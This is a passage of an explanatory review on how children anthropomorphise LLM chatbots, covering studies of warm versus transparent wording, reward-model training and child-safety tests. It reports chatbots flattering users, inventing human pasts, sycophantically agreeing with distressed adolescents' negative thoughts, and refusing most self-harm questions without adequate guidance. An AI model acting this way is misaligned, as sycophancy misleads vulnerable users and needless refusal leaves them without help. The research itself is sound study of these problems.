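Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies from 2022 to 2025 in which people under 18 used chatbots built on large language models. They grouped the features that seemed to encourage anthropomorphism into four "drivers", then checked these against the three-factor theory:

- **Human-like persona (19 studies).** Designers gave the chatbot a voice, a personality or a life story. One chatbot, Noel, played a 12-year-old with low vision. This driver corresponds to elicited agent knowledge.
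- **Supportive companionship (16 studies).** The chatbot introduced itself as a friend, joked or offered encouragement, which corresponds to sociality motivation.
- **Adaptive scaffolding (14 studies).** The chatbot adjusted its help to the child, for example by asking harder questions over time or encouraging a child who had gone quiet. Jayathilake and Ma link this to effectance motivation.
- **Non-human embodiment (10 studies).** The chatbot appeared as an animal, a plant or a cartoon. The reviewers treat this as an addition to the theory.

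The link between adaptive scaffolding and effectance motivation is the least convincing. According to the theory, people imagine a mind to make an unpredictable thing easier to understand. Jayathilake and Ma argue that scaffolding works by reducing uncertainty, but a system that is already easy to understand should leave less need to imagine a mind. Children may see a helpful chatbot as a teacher because teachers usually help them in this way, which would again be elicited agent knowledge. Breakdowns fit effectance motivation better. In the review's examples, some children said that a chatbot that had stopped responding was hungry, tired, scared or dead.

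The fourth driver is coherent conversation. Children attributed minds to chatbots that looked like an emu, a penguin, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent conversation is enough to produce anthropomorphism whatever the chatbot looks like, and that a robot's face may therefore do less to prevent it than designers expect.

The studies support the claim that a non-human appearance doesn't stop children from attributing a mind to a character, but not the stronger claim that conversation alone is enough to make them do so. Many of these characters also had cartoon faces, voices or movements that matched their speech, and the reviewers report no comparison of characters that looked the same but differed in how coherently they talked. Talking penguins are also familiar from picture books, where they have feelings and friends, so a penguin isn't a neutral test of a machine-like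 design. Designers who want to reduce anthropomorphism still have good reason to consider a chatbot's words as well as its face, as researchers did when they compared relational and transparent styles.

Jayathilake and Ma also describe five outcomes:

| Outcome | Studies | What children did |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties | 20 | Treated the chatbot as a friend, parent figure, teacher or teammate |
| Human explanations for failures | 12 | Called it tired or stupid, or rephrased a question as they might for a friend |
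| Contradictory moral behaviour | 12 | Thanked it politely, felt inferior to it or, in one study, deliberately abused it |
| Testing social limits | 10 | Told it secrets, asked about its favourite things or checked whether it remembered them |
| "Dual consciousness" | 8 | Knew that it was a program and still treated it as a social being |

These numbers are counts of studies, so they don't show how common any of these reactions is among children. Most of the studies lasted one or a few sessions, and 28 used OpenAI's models.

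The last outcome is the most useful for understanding how a child can call a chatbot a machine and a friend in the same conversation. Jayathilake and Ma describe a child who might say that humans programmed the chatbot and then ask it for its favourite colour. They regard this as willing suspension of disbelief, much like enjoying a film. But they also include in this outcome children who said a chatbot was made by humans yet could think for itself. Those children may instead have sincerely believed that people can build a thing that thinks, which is not a contradiction. Asking "Is it a machine?" cannot separate these cases, because both kinds of children would say yes.

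Jayathilake and Ma's conclusions about age also call for caution. They sorted the studies they reviewed by the developmental stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought children under about seven readily see life and intention in objects. Only a fifth of the studies included children this young, and the reviewers counted a study with a wide age range towards every stage it covered. They say dual consciousness is largely absent in the youngest group, although their table lists two forms of it for that group. They also present romantic attachment and deliberate abuse as specific to adolescence, but both findings come from one study.

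### Telling stories with a chatbot, a parent or both

For *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) invited 23 children aged five and six, each with a parent, to a university laboratory. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before, but 21 had used a smart speaker. All the children were white, and most had parents with university degrees.

Each child drew a picture with the parent and then told a story about it in three sessions of up to ten minutes. In one session the child's partner was Fluffo, a cartoon red panda whose lines GPT-4 wrote, and in another it was the parent. The order of these two sessions varied. In the last session, the child told the story with both partners.

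Afterwards they asked the children yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, with five questions on each topic. They discarded the questions on intentions and desires because too many answers were missing. The average scores on the rest, out of 5, were:

| Ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing and other senses | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |
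| Pretending, joking and other imagination | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The children gave their parents higher scores than Fluffo on every topic, but they also credited Fluffo with a great deal. The gap was widest for emotions and narrowest for understanding, though that pattern could be due to chance. Fluffo's scores may have been inflated because the questions offered no "maybe" for children who were unsure, and because the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child who said that Fluffo could be happy may have meant the red panda in the story rather than the software.

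During the sessions, the children wore caps that used near-infrared light to measure oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface (fNIRS). More oxygen suggests a more active area. Kim and colleagues focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is often active when people think about what someone else knows or intends. They had usable recordings from at most 18 children.

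Children who gave Fluffo higher scores for seeing and hearing had more activity on the right side of this region when they were alone with Fluffo (a correlation of .68), but less when the parent joined in (–.66). The scores had no such relationship with activity when the child was with the parent and without Fluffo. Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can see and hear works hard to guess what it wants, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies.

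Parental presence may have had this effect, but the study's design makes it hard to tell. The joint session always came last, when the children already knew Fluffo and the task, a problem Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured activity in each session relative to the average across all three. A child who was well above that average with Fluffo alone therefore had to be below it in at least one other session, so the two correlations are not independent evidence.

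Brain activity also cannot show what a child was thinking. The prefrontal cortex is involved in controlling attention and managing emotions as well as in thinking about other minds, so a child could produce a similar signal while wondering what Fluffo wanted, planning the end of the story or feeling uneasy. The signal cannot show whether a child believed that Fluffo had a mind or was playing along, or whether the experience was good for the child.

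The same caution applies to fear. Children who showed more activity while alone with Fluffo reported feeling more scared (a correlation of .59), but the researchers asked about mood only once, after the last session, and did not correct this exploratory result for the number of comparisons they made. Few children were frightened. Fear ratings averaged 1.27 on a scale starting at 1, while happiness ratings averaged 3.64.

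The behavioural results differed from the brain recordings. The children exchanged turns more than four times as often with a parent as with Fluffo, and the parent's presence did not make the conversation with Fluffo livelier. Children who attributed more of a mind to Fluffo did not take more turns with it. Yet when the researchers asked 20 of the children who they would like to tell stories with next time, 10 chose Fluffo and the parent together, 6 chose Fluffo alone and 3 chose the parent alone.

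Kim and colleagues recommend that parents join in when young children use chatbots, which is sensible because a parent can correct a mistake or answer a worried question. But they asked the children about Fluffo's abilities only at the end, so they could not tell whether a parent's presence had changed what the children believed about it.

### Clever, feeling or worth protecting

In autumn 2022, Andries and Robertson gave a questionnaire to 166 pupils aged 8 to 11 at two schools in well-off parts of central Scotland. Nearly all had a smart speaker at home, usually an Alexa. When asked what kind of thing Alexa was, 82% chose "artificial intelligence", 15% an object and only 1% a human. Their views of what it could do were more varied:

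| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Can it make decisions? | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Does it have friends? | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Most of the children thought the speaker was smart, but far fewer thought it had feelings. In the interviews, they often used "smart" to mean having quick access to many facts, and by that standard they were right. Small changes in a question's wording also seem to affect the answers. A third of the children said the speaker could make decisions, but only 13% said it chose to do things, perhaps because choosing suggests wanting something, while a decision can be as simple as picking a song. The last row may contain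 an error, because Andries and Robertson give the same three percentages for a question about throwing away a broken speaker.

Researchers often report that younger children attribute more feelings to machines than older ones do. The Scottish results fit this only in part. The younger pupils were more inclined to think that a speaker could be offended or feel left out. But when asked directly about feelings, 40% of both the 8-year-olds and the 11-year-olds said no, while the 9- and 10-year-olds were most often unsure. The pattern reversed for intelligence, with the 11-year-olds the most likely to call Alexa smart, even though they knew it made mistakes. The researchers had only 33 to 55 pupils of each age, and they compared different children rather than following the same ones as they grew up.

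The older children in the interviews tended to deny that smart speakers had feelings, although some thought that future machines might. One said that a "proper" artificial intelligence with feelings should not have to keep helping a rude user, but that Alexa had no feelings to hurt. This child distinguished whether a machine could ever have feelings from whether Alexa does, two questions that adults often confuse.

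Moral standing, which means that a thing can be wronged and not just damaged, is different from having feelings or a mind. In 2023, Tess Flanagan and colleagues published a study of how 127 children aged 4 to 11 viewed Alexa, the Nao robot and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend*, from the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, explains that the children could distinguish the devices' mental abilities and recognised that a Roomba moves by itself without having feelings. Yet according to Andries and Robertson, the children thought it wrong to harm any of the three.

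A child can disapprove of harming a machine without believing that it can suffer. They may think that smashing a vacuum cleaner is wrong because it belongs to someone, because breaking it is wasteful or because smashing things is bad behaviour. Children in the Scottish interviews gave several such reasons, and many who did not want to throw away a broken speaker were worried about the environment. But one suggested giving it a gravestone in the garden, and another said that you can't throw a speaker down the stairs because you can't throw a child down the stairs either.

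Children don't always act on these principles. A child may disapprove of breaking Alexa and still enjoy insulting it in front of friends. For *Alexa, what are you?* (2020), Festerling and Siraj watched 27 German children aged 6 to 10 talk to voice assistants in groups. Some said "please" and "thank you", but more were unfriendly or aggressive, saying things like "you stupid thing". The children also thought that an assistant always had to answer, whereas a person had the right to stay silent.

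Holding a machine accountable for its actions is different from thinking it can be wronged. People think a baby can be wronged, for example, but don't hold it accountable for what it does. Andries and Robertson cite 2012 work by Peter Kahn and colleagues, in which people held a machine that spoke to them more accountable for its actions than they would a vending machine. If children reason similarly, a child who gets bad advice from a chatbot may feel that it has lied to them or let them down, and may not think to blame the company that made it.

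### An error, a game or a new kind of thing

Researchers disagree about whether adults should correct children who attribute minds to machines. Those who consider this a mistake often blame the machines' design. Festerling and Siraj cite Sharkey and Sharkey's argument that humanlike machines deceive people, especially children, into overestimating them. They also cite Sherry Turkle, who considers a simulated relationship inferior to a human one however much the user enjoys it. She believes these machines appeal to people's vulnerabilities rather than their needs, and that children who befriend voice assistants risk forgetting what it means to be human.

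Another possibility is that children are pretending, as a four-year-old does when she feeds a doll she knows isn't hungry. Pretending probably explains some of what children say to chatbots, but it is a poor explanation for the Scottish pupils who answered "maybe" to a plain question about feelings on a classroom questionnaire.

Festerling and Siraj reject both views as general accounts. They borrow an argument against pretence from the philosopher Johanna Seibt. Someone who only pretends to make a promise has not made one, but a child who asks Alexa a question and waits for the reply really is interacting with it. This shows that the interaction is real, but not what the child believes. A person can thank a chatbot out of habit and mean it, without an opinion on whether it can feel gratitude.

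Festerling and Siraj argue against the view that children are mistaken when they attribute minds to chatbots. They draw on the pragmatism of William James, who judged ideas by how well they help people deal with experience. In their account, people drew the line between human and non-human because it was useful, and adults drew it when only humans could talk. Children who have talked to machines all their lives may draw it somewhere else, and adults who call this anthropomorphism may be using an outdated concept. Kahn and colleagues had already proposed that such machines could form a new category, neither person nor thing, that children keep as they grow up.

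There is some evidence that children apply different rules to machines and people. Andries and Robertson cite earlier studies in which children said that voice assistants were not alive and could not breathe, but did have mental and social qualities. A group of German children expected assistants to be faster and more accurate with facts, and people to be better at conversation, common sense and creativity. In a study by Yip and colleagues, children wanted a voice assistant to make them laugh but found the idea of the assistant laughing disturbing. Expectations about machines also seem to develop with experience. When Brink, Gray and Wellman tested 240 people aged 3 to 18, they found that unease about very humanlike robots did not appear until about age nine.

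Children's uncertainty about what belongs in the new category makes it harder to accept. A child who answers "maybe" may think that Alexa has feelings of an in-between kind, or may simply not know. Kahn's hypothesis requires that children mean the first and continue to believe it over the years. Studies that question each child only once cannot establish either point.

Mistaken beliefs are also harder to defend on pragmatist grounds than they may seem. Suppose a speaker goes silent because the internet connection has failed, and a child who thinks it is sulking apologises and waits. The belief fails James's test because it leads the child to do something that doesn't help. Believing that a speaker is smart, meaning that it has quick access to facts, passes the test quite well. So whether a child is mistaken depends on what exactly the child attributes to the machine.

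Feelings are the hardest case because adults don't agree on whether chatbots have them. Bhat and Long state flatly that chatbots do not understand, feel or care. Other experts consider it an open question whether some AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake, because scientists don't agree on what makes anything conscious. A parent who tells a child that a chatbot definitely has no feelings is therefore stating a disputed view as fact, though there is also no good evidence that the chatbot will be sad if the child logs off.

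A parent can tell a worried child much of what the child needs to know without settling this dispute. The parent can truthfully say that a chatbot is not a person and that it has no stomach, so it doesn't get hungry. The parent can also explain that the chatbot learned to write "I missed you" from text in which people said this to one another, so the sentence alone is not evidence that it missed anyone.

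## How a chatbot's wording changes closeness and trust

Developers partly control whether a chatbot produces lines like "I missed you", since they can train it to use or avoid them. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how such wording affects young adolescents' impressions of a chatbot.

### Two conversations about a group project

The researchers recruited 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, through an American online research platform. They preregistered the study, publicly filing their plan so that others could compare it with what they reported. Of the adolescents, 94% had used a chatbot and 58% had used a companion app.

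Every participant read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers had GPT-4.5 write a "relational" conversation, in which the AI acts like a best friend, and a "transparent" one, in which it is caring but makes clear it has no feelings. The relational chatbot's lines included "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", while the transparent chatbot's included "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". The conversations were 175 and 179 words long, and in both, the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the group.

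The adolescents then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

All the differences except the one for helpfulness were statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that warm wording makes a chatbot seem closer, more human and more trustworthy, while adolescents find both styles similarly helpful.

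Finally, the adolescents chose a chatbot for themselves and the parents chose one for their child. Most people in both groups chose the relational chatbot (66.8% of adolescents and 53.4% of parents). The transparent one was the choice of 13.8% of adolescents and 28.8% of parents, and the rest thought the two equally good. These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither. Among the adolescents, 27 wanted neither chatbot, compared with 35 who chose the transparent one.

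Parents were more cautious than their children, but most still preferred the warm style. The answer sheets may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", whereas the parents' form also described one as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other as the honest "helper" chatbot. The word "honest" may have influenced some parents' choices as much as the conversation did.

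### Problems with the comparison

The adolescents in this experiment judged how a chatbot had treated an imaginary student and did not talk to a chatbot themselves, so their closeness ratings are more like first impressions than signs of a bond. A warm line that appeals to someone at first might irritate them by the tenth conversation, or matter more once they have confided in the chatbot.

The student's lines also differ between the conversations. In the relational one, the student begins with "Today was awful", later thanks the chatbot and ends with a plan. In the other, the student begins with "Today wasn't good" and worries about seeming annoying. Readers may have credited the relational chatbot for differences in how the student was written, since that student seemed more upset at the start and more grateful later.

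The two chatbots also give slightly different advice. When the student feels that the group doesn't care, the relational chatbot answers "But I care", which accepts the student's reading of events and contrasts the chatbot with the classmates. The transparent chatbot suggests that groups sometimes overlook good ideas by accident. It also cites unnamed research, which could make it more or less convincing. It mentions its lack of feelings only once, so the comparison is mainly between a personal and an impersonal tone and doesn't show whether repeated reminders work.

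The human-likeness score averages five scales, including "fake" to "realistic" and "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly", so an adolescent could give a chatbot a high score for natural writing without believing that it feels anything. Participants rated trust on a single scale from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", and they saw no wrong answers that they could accept or reject. The result shows that style can raise reported trust when readers have no evidence that one chatbot is more accurate than the other, but it doesn't show that warm wording makes adolescents believe more false answers.

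Closeness and helpfulness were also each measured with a single rating, and the conclusion about helpfulness is the weakest. The gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), but only the trust gap was significant (*p* = .015, against .082 for helpfulness). A non-significant gap is not evidence that helpfulness was equal. To show that, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how small a gap counts as negligible and then show that the true gap was smaller.

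The helpfulness gap was not significant in the main analysis, but it became significant in supplementary analyses that adjusted for companion-app use or for a diagnosis of anxiety or depression. It remained non-significant in the one that adjusted for how often adolescents used ChatGPT. For human-likeness, the F statistic, which measures how clearly a difference stands out from random variation, rose from 5.1 in the main analysis to 102.5 after adjusting for companion-app use. This may be because the software estimated the effect of style with each background variable set to zero, including age, even though the participants were adolescents. Judging by the averages, adolescents probably also found the warm chatbot somewhat more helpful, so plainer wording may have a drawback.

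### Who preferred the warm chatbot

Kim and colleagues also examined whether the adolescents' relationships and distress were related to which chatbot they chose. They used standard questionnaires on which 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Parents rated family relationships, and adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety.

| Measure | Chose relational | Chose transparent |
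|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Adolescents who chose the relational chatbot also had poorer peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots equally. Chatbot preference had no clear link with depressive symptoms, and its link with social isolation was too weak to separate one group from another. The researchers interpret the pattern as social compensation, in which people look to technology for support they lack elsewhere. This fits the idea of sociality motivation, the wish for company.

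But the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had average anxiety close to the norm, while the 35 or so who chose the transparent chatbot were unusually calm. Two-thirds of those who expressed a view chose the relational chatbot. Differences between the preference groups accounted for only about 5% of the variation in family relationships and less for stress and anxiety, so a company could not identify a vulnerable child from a preference for friendly replies.

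Girls reported more stress, anxiety and isolation than boys, yet boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher on every measure. If distress were the main source of its appeal, girls would probably have rated it higher. The study also collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether poor relationships lead adolescents towards warm chatbots or whether something else explains both. It did not measure dependence.

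### The parts of warm wording

The relational conversation mixed so many cues that a designer could not tell from the results which one to change. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, provide a vocabulary for separating them. They collected 395 pieces of chatbot output from news stories, research and social media in which someone had called a system human-like or described an exchange with it as harmful. From these they derived 19 types of expression. The most relevant ones for a warm reply to a child fall into five groups:

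| Part | Example from the collection | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of feeling | "I'm excited for you!" (Replika) | The system has emotions |
| First person | "well at least we're outside!" (Friend) | It has a self and shares the user's situation |
| Flattery | "You are one of my favorite users" (Bing Chat) | It knows people and prefers this one |
| Commitment | "I'm here to be a supportive friend" (Pi) | It can keep up a relationship |
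| Human biography | "I used to be the same way" (Bard) | It has a past and a body |

In the taxonomy, flattery and commitment mostly come under expressions of relationships rather than being separate types. A single sentence can also combine several parts. In the relational conversation, "I'm proud you're thinking about trying again" uses the first person, claims a feeling and praises the student.

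The parts differ in how misleading they are. Bard's line came from a reply about incense, which it has never smelled, so the biography is false. A company may break a promise to be there "anytime" by changing or closing the service. Another line from the relational conversation, "Your ideas matter so much", praises ideas that the student never described. Claims of feeling are harder to classify because experts disagree about whether a chatbot could feel anything. The word "I" may be only a convenient way to write.

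Wording can make a system seem human without being warm. DeVrio and colleagues count hostile output, such as Bing Chat's "Why are you so stubborn?", as humanlike because opposing someone suggests a will. They also count "I'm just a language model!", since a system that describes its own limits can appear to know itself. The transparent chatbot in the experiment had the same problem, because it denied having feelings but then used the verb "knows", which suggests a mind.

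Expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", are a harder case because they may stop a child from relying on a wrong answer but also suggest a speaker who can judge what it knows. Removing every human-like expression would also remove some that help children calibrate their trust. The taxonomy can't show which effect matters more, because the researchers catalogued expressions and did not measure how strongly each one affects readers, let alone children.

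### Rewriting a reply step by step

In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues asked how people would make chatbot output less human-like. They had 350 American adults mark and rewrite what seemed human in examples from a set of 700 replies. From these edits and earlier research, they compiled 28 types of change.

Suppose a 10-year-old tells a chatbot that she ate lunch alone, and it replies: "Oh no, I'm so sorry! I hated eating alone when I was at school. You're the kindest person I know, and I'll always be here for you. I think you should ask someone in your class to sit with you tomorrow." A designer could revise this invented reply as follows:

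| Change | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Delete "I hated eating alone when I was at school." | A false human past |
| Replace "Oh no, I'm so sorry!" with "Eating lunch alone can feel horrible." | The claim of sympathy, but not the acknowledgement of her feelings |
| Delete "You're the kindest person I know" | Flattery, and the suggestion that the chatbot knows other people |
| Delete "and I'll always be here for you" | A promise that the company may not keep |
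| Replace "I think you should ask" with "You could ask" | The first person, the claim of thinking and some of the pressure |

The reply is now: "Eating lunch alone can feel horrible. You could ask someone in your class to sit with you tomorrow." A designer might add a sentence saying that a parent or teacher can help if it keeps happening. This directs the girl towards people who can do more than reply, though it doesn't make the chatbot any less human-like.

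Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also removed advice, follow-up questions and the word "you", and made sentences more mechanical. Applying all of these changes to a reply to a lonely child might produce "Solitary lunches can cause distress", which sounds less human but is useless to the child. The participants tried to keep replies useful, and sometimes added politeness instead of removing it.

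Some edits did not achieve their purpose. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years, which still gave it a false past. Others removed expressions of doubt from statements of fact but added them to opinions, both to sound more objective. Participants also saw spelling mistakes as human, so a designer following their intuitions would correct a chatbot's spelling, which might make it seem more authoritative.

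Cheng and colleagues' catalogue of 28 changes to chatbot output is more useful as a list of options than as proof that they work. The researchers did not test the changes on new readers, and all their participants were adults. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed such changes, only five had tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

### Why training favours warmth and agreement

A chatbot can become affectionate through training, even if its developers never instruct it to be. After a language model's initial training on text, developers usually train it further on judgments of its replies. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores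 highly.

Many reward models assume that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the replies' scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Among the adolescents in the experiment who had a preference, 169 chose the relational chatbot and 35 chose the transparent one, so 83% (169/204) preferred the relational style. If their choices were used as ratings to train a reward model, it would have to score relational replies about 1.6 points higher to match that percentage, since ln(169/35) ≈ 1.57. Training the chatbot with that reward model would then push it towards relational wording. The calculation does not measure whether the advice was sound or good for the child.

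The same process can reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If raters like agreement, the reward model learns to score it higher. Sycophancy is different from warmth. "That sounds horrible, but they may not have noticed" and "But I care" are both kind, but only the first offers the student an alternative to their worst interpretation. A developer could therefore train a chatbot to disagree more without making it colder. This matters most when a young person is in despair. Kim and colleagues refer to widely reported cases in which adolescents died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots that used affirming language and sometimes agreed with their negative thoughts.

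Outside researchers rarely see how companies train chatbots, so they have to infer the effects of training from finished products. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots from four companies behaved much alike, often validating users' feelings but seldom claiming a family or a childhood. The researchers suggest that companies train chatbots in similar ways, suppressing false biographies while amplifying friendliness. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same models before and after this training. When they had a language model play the human user, they had to instruct it not to flatter the chatbot or agree with it too much, which is another hint that training amplifies friendliness.

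Companies can also treat agreement and friendliness as separate goals. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5 advertised both less sycophancy and a style like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". A chatbot can therefore become less likely to agree with a child's mistake while sounding even more like a friend.

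Letting users set a chatbot's tone may not reduce anthropomorphism. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave 60 adults sliders to adjust eight of a chatbot's traits, including engagement and subservience, while they talked to it. The participants valued the control, but they also saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported trusting it more. If children responded the same way, giving them a slider to make a chatbot less warm might still make it seem more human.

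### Counting human-like behaviour over several turns

To find out how often chatbots use such wording, Ibrahim and colleagues built an automated test of 14 behaviours, from first-person pronouns and empathy to claims of having a body. It works like this:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as one about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity, and adapted each to eight situations, including planning a trip and coping with social anxiety.
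2. A language model played the user and continued each of the 960 conversations for five turns, which produced 4,800 replies from every chatbot.
3. Three other language models checked the replies for 13 of the behaviours. A behaviour counted when at least two of them found it. A simple word count covered first-person pronouns.

The tested systems were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all 2024 models that have since been replaced. Each used first-person pronouns and validation in more than half of its replies. Human-like behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, the uses closest to a child seeking comfort.

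For nine of the 14 human-like behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test that stops after one reply would miss them. This doesn't mean that chatbots become more human-like as they talk. If a rare behaviour were equally likely to first appear in any of the five turns, 80% of first appearances would still come after turn one. Human-like replies were also more likely after other human-like replies. The chatbot may have been continuing its own pattern, or the topic may have prompted such replies throughout.

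Some of the counts are imprecise because human raters disagreed about what to count. They agreed only 56% of the time on whether a reply showed empathy, for a reliability score of 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were much more consistent about whether a reply claimed a personal history (0.62). A company could therefore enforce a ban on such claims more reliably than a limit on empathy.

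To check that the behaviours matter to users, the researchers had 1,101 adults chat for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini instructed to show either many or few of them. The version showing many scored 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the version showing few scored 3.25. Unlike the adolescents in the experiment with written conversations, these adults talked to a live system, so wording evidently has some effect in actual use too. However, the two versions differed in many behaviours at once, and the study included no children.

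### Tests with simulated children

Newer tests examine how chatbots respond to questions a child might ask, but few measure anthropomorphism directly. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) put 500 such questions to 13 models, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked each question first with no sign of the user's age, then with details suggesting the user was a child, and then with an instruction that the user was 7 to 11 years old. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety, supportive tone and boundary-setting.

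The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing indicated the user's age. Details suggesting the user was a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and the explicit instruction raised them by 1.67 points over the original question. So one sentence about age can change a chatbot's replies considerably, if the company knows or can estimate the user's age. Quality fell by up to 0.96 points in longer conversations, where a simulated child kept asking follow-up questions.

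These scores are weak evidence about closeness. Replies earn points for a supportive, non-shaming tone and, where appropriate, referral to a safe adult, but claims of feeling and promises of loyalty are not scored separately. "I'll always be here for you" might lose no points, or even gain some for support. Arif and colleagues did find problems with coldness, however. When a question gave no sign of age, 84% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance, and removing friendly phrases from such replies would not make them safer.

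Other tests cover more systems. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that models from nine companies failed, on average, in nearly half of scenarios covering 25 kinds of risk. KORA, the project behind that test, also held 104 simulated conversations with each of 11 consumer apps in their default settings. Testing the apps matters because a company may add instructions, memory or a character that the underlying model lacks.

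The main weakness of all these tests is that they use simulated children. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) describes an attempt to improve the simulation, with artificial children at four stages of development who differ in traits such as volatility and how much of the conversation they take into account. The researchers checked the simulated children's language against recordings of real children and ran 1,200 conversations. But realistic language doesn't guarantee realistic reactions. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that a language model may not talk to a chatbot as a child would, and that short conversations miss a bond that grows over weeks. Such tests can measure how often a chatbot offers friendship, but not how real children respond to the offer.

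### How much warmth to keep

Supporters of warm chatbots argue that children say more to a system that seems kind. In the studies Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, some designers gave a chatbot the persona of an adolescent with worries, so that young users would confide in return. Other young people felt comfortable with a chatbot because it was "unbiased, nonjudgmental, accessible". Some parents surveyed by Kim and colleagues favoured the relational style for young people who felt lonely or judged by their peers.

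Telling a chatbot about bullying or abuse can help a child who has told nobody else, but only if the chatbot responds well and directs the child to someone who can act. It also gives a company sensitive information. A chatbot can be accessible and non-judgmental without inventing worries or claiming to care, so the young people's reasons for feeling comfortable support patience and a kind tone more than a human persona.

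To help children learn, a chatbot tutor may need to be responsive and encouraging, but there is little evidence that it must present itself as a friend. In the robot experiments, preschoolers were more receptive to a responsive robot, while six- to nine-year-olds most wanted to learn from a robot that could think rather than one that had emotions.

Keeping adolescents engaged is a more practical reason for some warmth. Those who find a careful chatbot dull can switch to a companion app that promises more, and the careful chatbot's plain wording would no longer protect them. No study described here tested whether they would switch. Companies also have a commercial reason to make this argument, since they may profit when children stay longer.

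Critics of relational wording worry about children who can't easily discount it. University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'* describes research by Nomisha Kurian on real cases in which an AI's exchanges with children, or with adult researchers posing as children, revealed potential risks. It argues that children have great difficulty recognizing that something that sounds human may be unable to form a proper emotional bond. Younger children may have the most difficulty, yet some of the most relational products are made for them. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three talking toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and rated the category's risk "unacceptable", partly because the toys' design encourages emotional attachment. The rating is based on the products' features, and the review did not measure attachment in children.

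Designers can keep some parts of a chatbot's warmth and drop others, though much of this disagreement is about warmth as a single quantity. Invented biographies and promises of permanent availability are the easiest to give up, because they mislead children and add nothing to the advice. Flattery is nearly as easy to replace with specific praise for something the child has done. Acknowledging that a bad day was bad is worth keeping, since it is true and a child may stop listening without it. The rewritten reply about lunch follows this approach, but the 11- to 15-year-olds in the experiment chose only between a chatbot that talked like a best friend and an assistant that cited research, with no version in between.

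## Whether it helps to tell children what the system is

Instead of changing how a chatbot talks, a company can simply tell the child that it is an AI. The transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment did mention its lack of feelings, but its tone differed in so many other ways that nobody can tell what the statement did by itself. Other researchers have tested such statements more directly. They take four main forms:

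| Form | Example | Belief it should change | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label at the start | "You are chatting with an AI" | That a person may be replying | The child already knows, or doesn't read it |
| Reminder during use | The same message every few hours | That the chatbot has become a friend like any other | The child knows better but is attached anyway, or finds the message upsetting |
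| Answer to "Are you real?" | "No, I'm a computer program" | Whatever the child is unsure about at that moment | The child never asks, or the chatbot stays in character |
| Explanation of how it works | A lesson on how language models produce text | That a fluent reply must be correct or heartfelt | The child can repeat the lesson but doesn't use it |

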